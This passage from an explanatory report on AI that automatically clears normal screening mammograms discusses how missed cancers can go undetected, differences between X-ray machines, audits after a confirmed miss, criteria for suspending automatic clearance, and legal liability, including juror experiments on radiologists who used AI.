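The weekly figures mostly describe healthy women, so they can hide a fall in the AI's sensitivity. In the made-up example at the start, the AI cleared 7,000 of 10,000 women, including 8 of the 80 with cancer. If its sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, it would clear 16 women with cancer instead of 8. The share of all women cleared would rise only from 70.00% to 70.08%, a change too small to detect on any weekly chart.

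A fault present from the start may produce no change. Blum and colleagues applied the same threshold to three types of X-ray machine in Switzerland. On the Siemens machines, the AI flagged 23.5% of women and missed 2 of the 62 cancers that screening had found. On the Philips machines, it flagged 5.0% and missed 12 of 33. A manager who saw only the share flagged might have thought the Philips sites were doing best.

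Giving the Philips machines their own threshold reduced the misses to eight, still almost a quarter of the cancers. Blum and colleagues therefore suggest that some machines may be unsuitable for the AI. A service that clears cases needs a sensitivity estimate for each type of machine. If it has too few past cancers from one type to make an estimate, it shouldn't clear images from that type.

The audit of cleared cases is therefore the only early check for missed cancers. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* recommends the same kind of audit for lung images, because staff report too few device failures for a hospital to rely on incident reports.

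### After a confirmed miss

Suppose a woman finds a lump 14 months after the AI cleared her mammogram, and reviewers agree that the cancer was visible and that a reader would have recalled her. The service should first look up her score, the threshold, the software version and the X-ray machine. These may show a simple fault, such as a missing image or an incorrect threshold.

If they don't, one miss is weak evidence that anything has changed. The hypothetical service in the previous section clears 30 such cancers a year even when the software works as expected, so staff need to find out whether her cancer is one of those or part of a cluster.

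Searching for cancers that look like hers may not help much. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* found that cancers missed by AI had a median size of 9 millimetres, compared with 21 for those missed by people, but it examined only 26 cancers. Neither Derby nor Birmingham found a pattern in the cancers their AI missed. It is probably more useful to search for women whose images came from the same machine, came after the same software change, or received similar scores.

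If her machine had an image-processing upgrade six weeks before her mammogram, one reader could reread all 600 mammograms the AI cleared on it during those weeks in about seven hours. At the service's usual miss rate of 1 in 2,000, those 600 cases would contain two or more further missed cancers only about 4% of the time. Finding two would strongly suggest that the upgrade was the cause, and the service should then reread every later case the AI cleared on that machine. Finding none would be less informative, since by the rule of three the miss rate could still be as high as 1 in 200.

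The 600 cases should go into an ordinary worklist to limit hindsight bias, which *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes as a major influence on judgements about missed abnormalities.

Meanwhile, a person should read every new case from that machine. The service could also lower the threshold elsewhere, so that readers see more cases with borderline scores. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends matching the response to the risk, from reviewing or recalibrating the software to restricting or withdrawing it.

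The woman should hear what happened, including that no person had looked at her mammogram. In England, health services have a legal duty of candour, which requires them to tell patients about serious safety incidents and apologise. If the rereading finds other women with suspicious images, they need an appointment straight away, even if the investigation has not yet established a cause.

The service should also report a missed cancer to the manufacturer and the regulator, which in the UK is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. Ten hospitals might each see one missed cancer after the same software update and dismiss it as bad luck, and only someone who receives all ten reports could see the pattern.

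### When to stop clearing cases

A service should write down its criteria for suspending automatic clearance before launch, so that concern about a backlog doesn't influence them. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* proposes predefined triggers for prostate biopsies, including a rise in missed cancers and worse results after a change of scanner, staining or software. The table adapts the idea to breast screening.

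| Event | Where to suspend clearing |
|---|---|
| New X-ray equipment, image processing or AI version | Wherever the change applies, until the retest is complete |
| An unexplained rise in the share cleared on one machine | On that machine |
| Two or more visible missed cancers with the same likely cause | Wherever that cause could apply |
| More missed cancers in the audit than its alarm level allows | Everywhere |
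| The audit has stopped, or the service is no longer keeping the scores | Everywhere |

These criteria are untested. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how health services oversee AI, found little direct evidence of how they monitor, adapt and retire it in practice. The last criterion may be the most important, because a service that has stopped auditing will find no missed cancers and may conclude that there are none.

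Suspending the AI is realistic only if someone can read the cases instead. For a service that clears 60,000 mammograms a year, having one person read each mammogram once would take about 13 hours a week at the average Norwegian reading time. That is manageable if the service has arranged it in advance. If it has already cut the readers' posts, its managers will be under pressure to keep the AI running while they investigate.

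One named clinician should be able to suspend clearing without the vendor's agreement. Restarting should require the results of a new silent run.

### Who answers for a missed cancer

The law on liability is unsettled. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* notes that traditional legal doctrine holds the clinician liable, but that this doctrine becomes harder to apply as software makes more of the decision. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of radiologists expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% wanted to share it with the manufacturer.

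If the AI cleared the case, no reader made a decision that a court could examine. The patient's claim would probably be against the hospital or screening programme, which chose to let the AI clear cases, set the threshold and ran the audit. The manufacturer might be liable if the product was defective, although *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, an article on the UK and Ireland, notes that courts have seemed reluctant to hold developers liable. A hospital that cleared cases with a product not certified for that use would find a claim harder to defend. A service's contract should state who pays for such claims and who must supply the software's records.

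If a reader saw the images, their own judgement comes into question, whether or not the AI agreed. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes an experiment in which 1,334 members of the public acted as jurors. Each read about a patient, or the patient's family, suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers varied only what the jurors learned about the AI. The table shows the share who sided against the radiologist.

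| What the jurors learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Overruling an AI that was right hurt the radiologist with jurors, while agreeing with an AI that was wrong had no clear effect. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) suggests that people tend to assume AI is never wrong, which would explain why learning the AI's error rates made jurors more lenient, at least in the brain bleed case.

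The false omission rate of 1% shouldn't have reassured them much, since in breast screening a program that called everyone healthy would do better.

Whether the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result also affects how people judge a missed diagnosis. In a second experiment, 282 people considered a case in which the AI correctly flagged a brain scan but the radiologist saw no bleed. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 74.7% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. In Pesapane's experiment, reading the images first did little to stop radiologists from adopting the AI's mistakes, so it may protect radiologists in court more than it protects patients.

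In these experiments, people read a short written case and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another. Many countries don't use juries for such claims. German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, so *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) included German doctors. The case concerned a chemotherapy dose for ovarian cancer. On a seven-point scale of reasonableness, the German doctors rated a physician who accepted AI advice that matched standard care 6.03 on average, and one who rejected it 5.31. American laypeople gave 5.45 and 4.74. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, accepting and rejecting it scored about the same.

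Readers who expect to be judged this way have a reason to recall any woman the AI flags. Grayson Baird, who worked on both juror experiments, warns in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that this would cause patients anxiety and lead to unnecessary tests. The London arbitrators made about 25 correct decisions for each cancer they wrongly dismissed, but a court would hear only about the missed cancer. A hospital that wants its readers to overrule the AI's false alarms should therefore record all their decisions, including the correct ones, and tell them in advance that it will defend a careful decision that turns out to be wrong.
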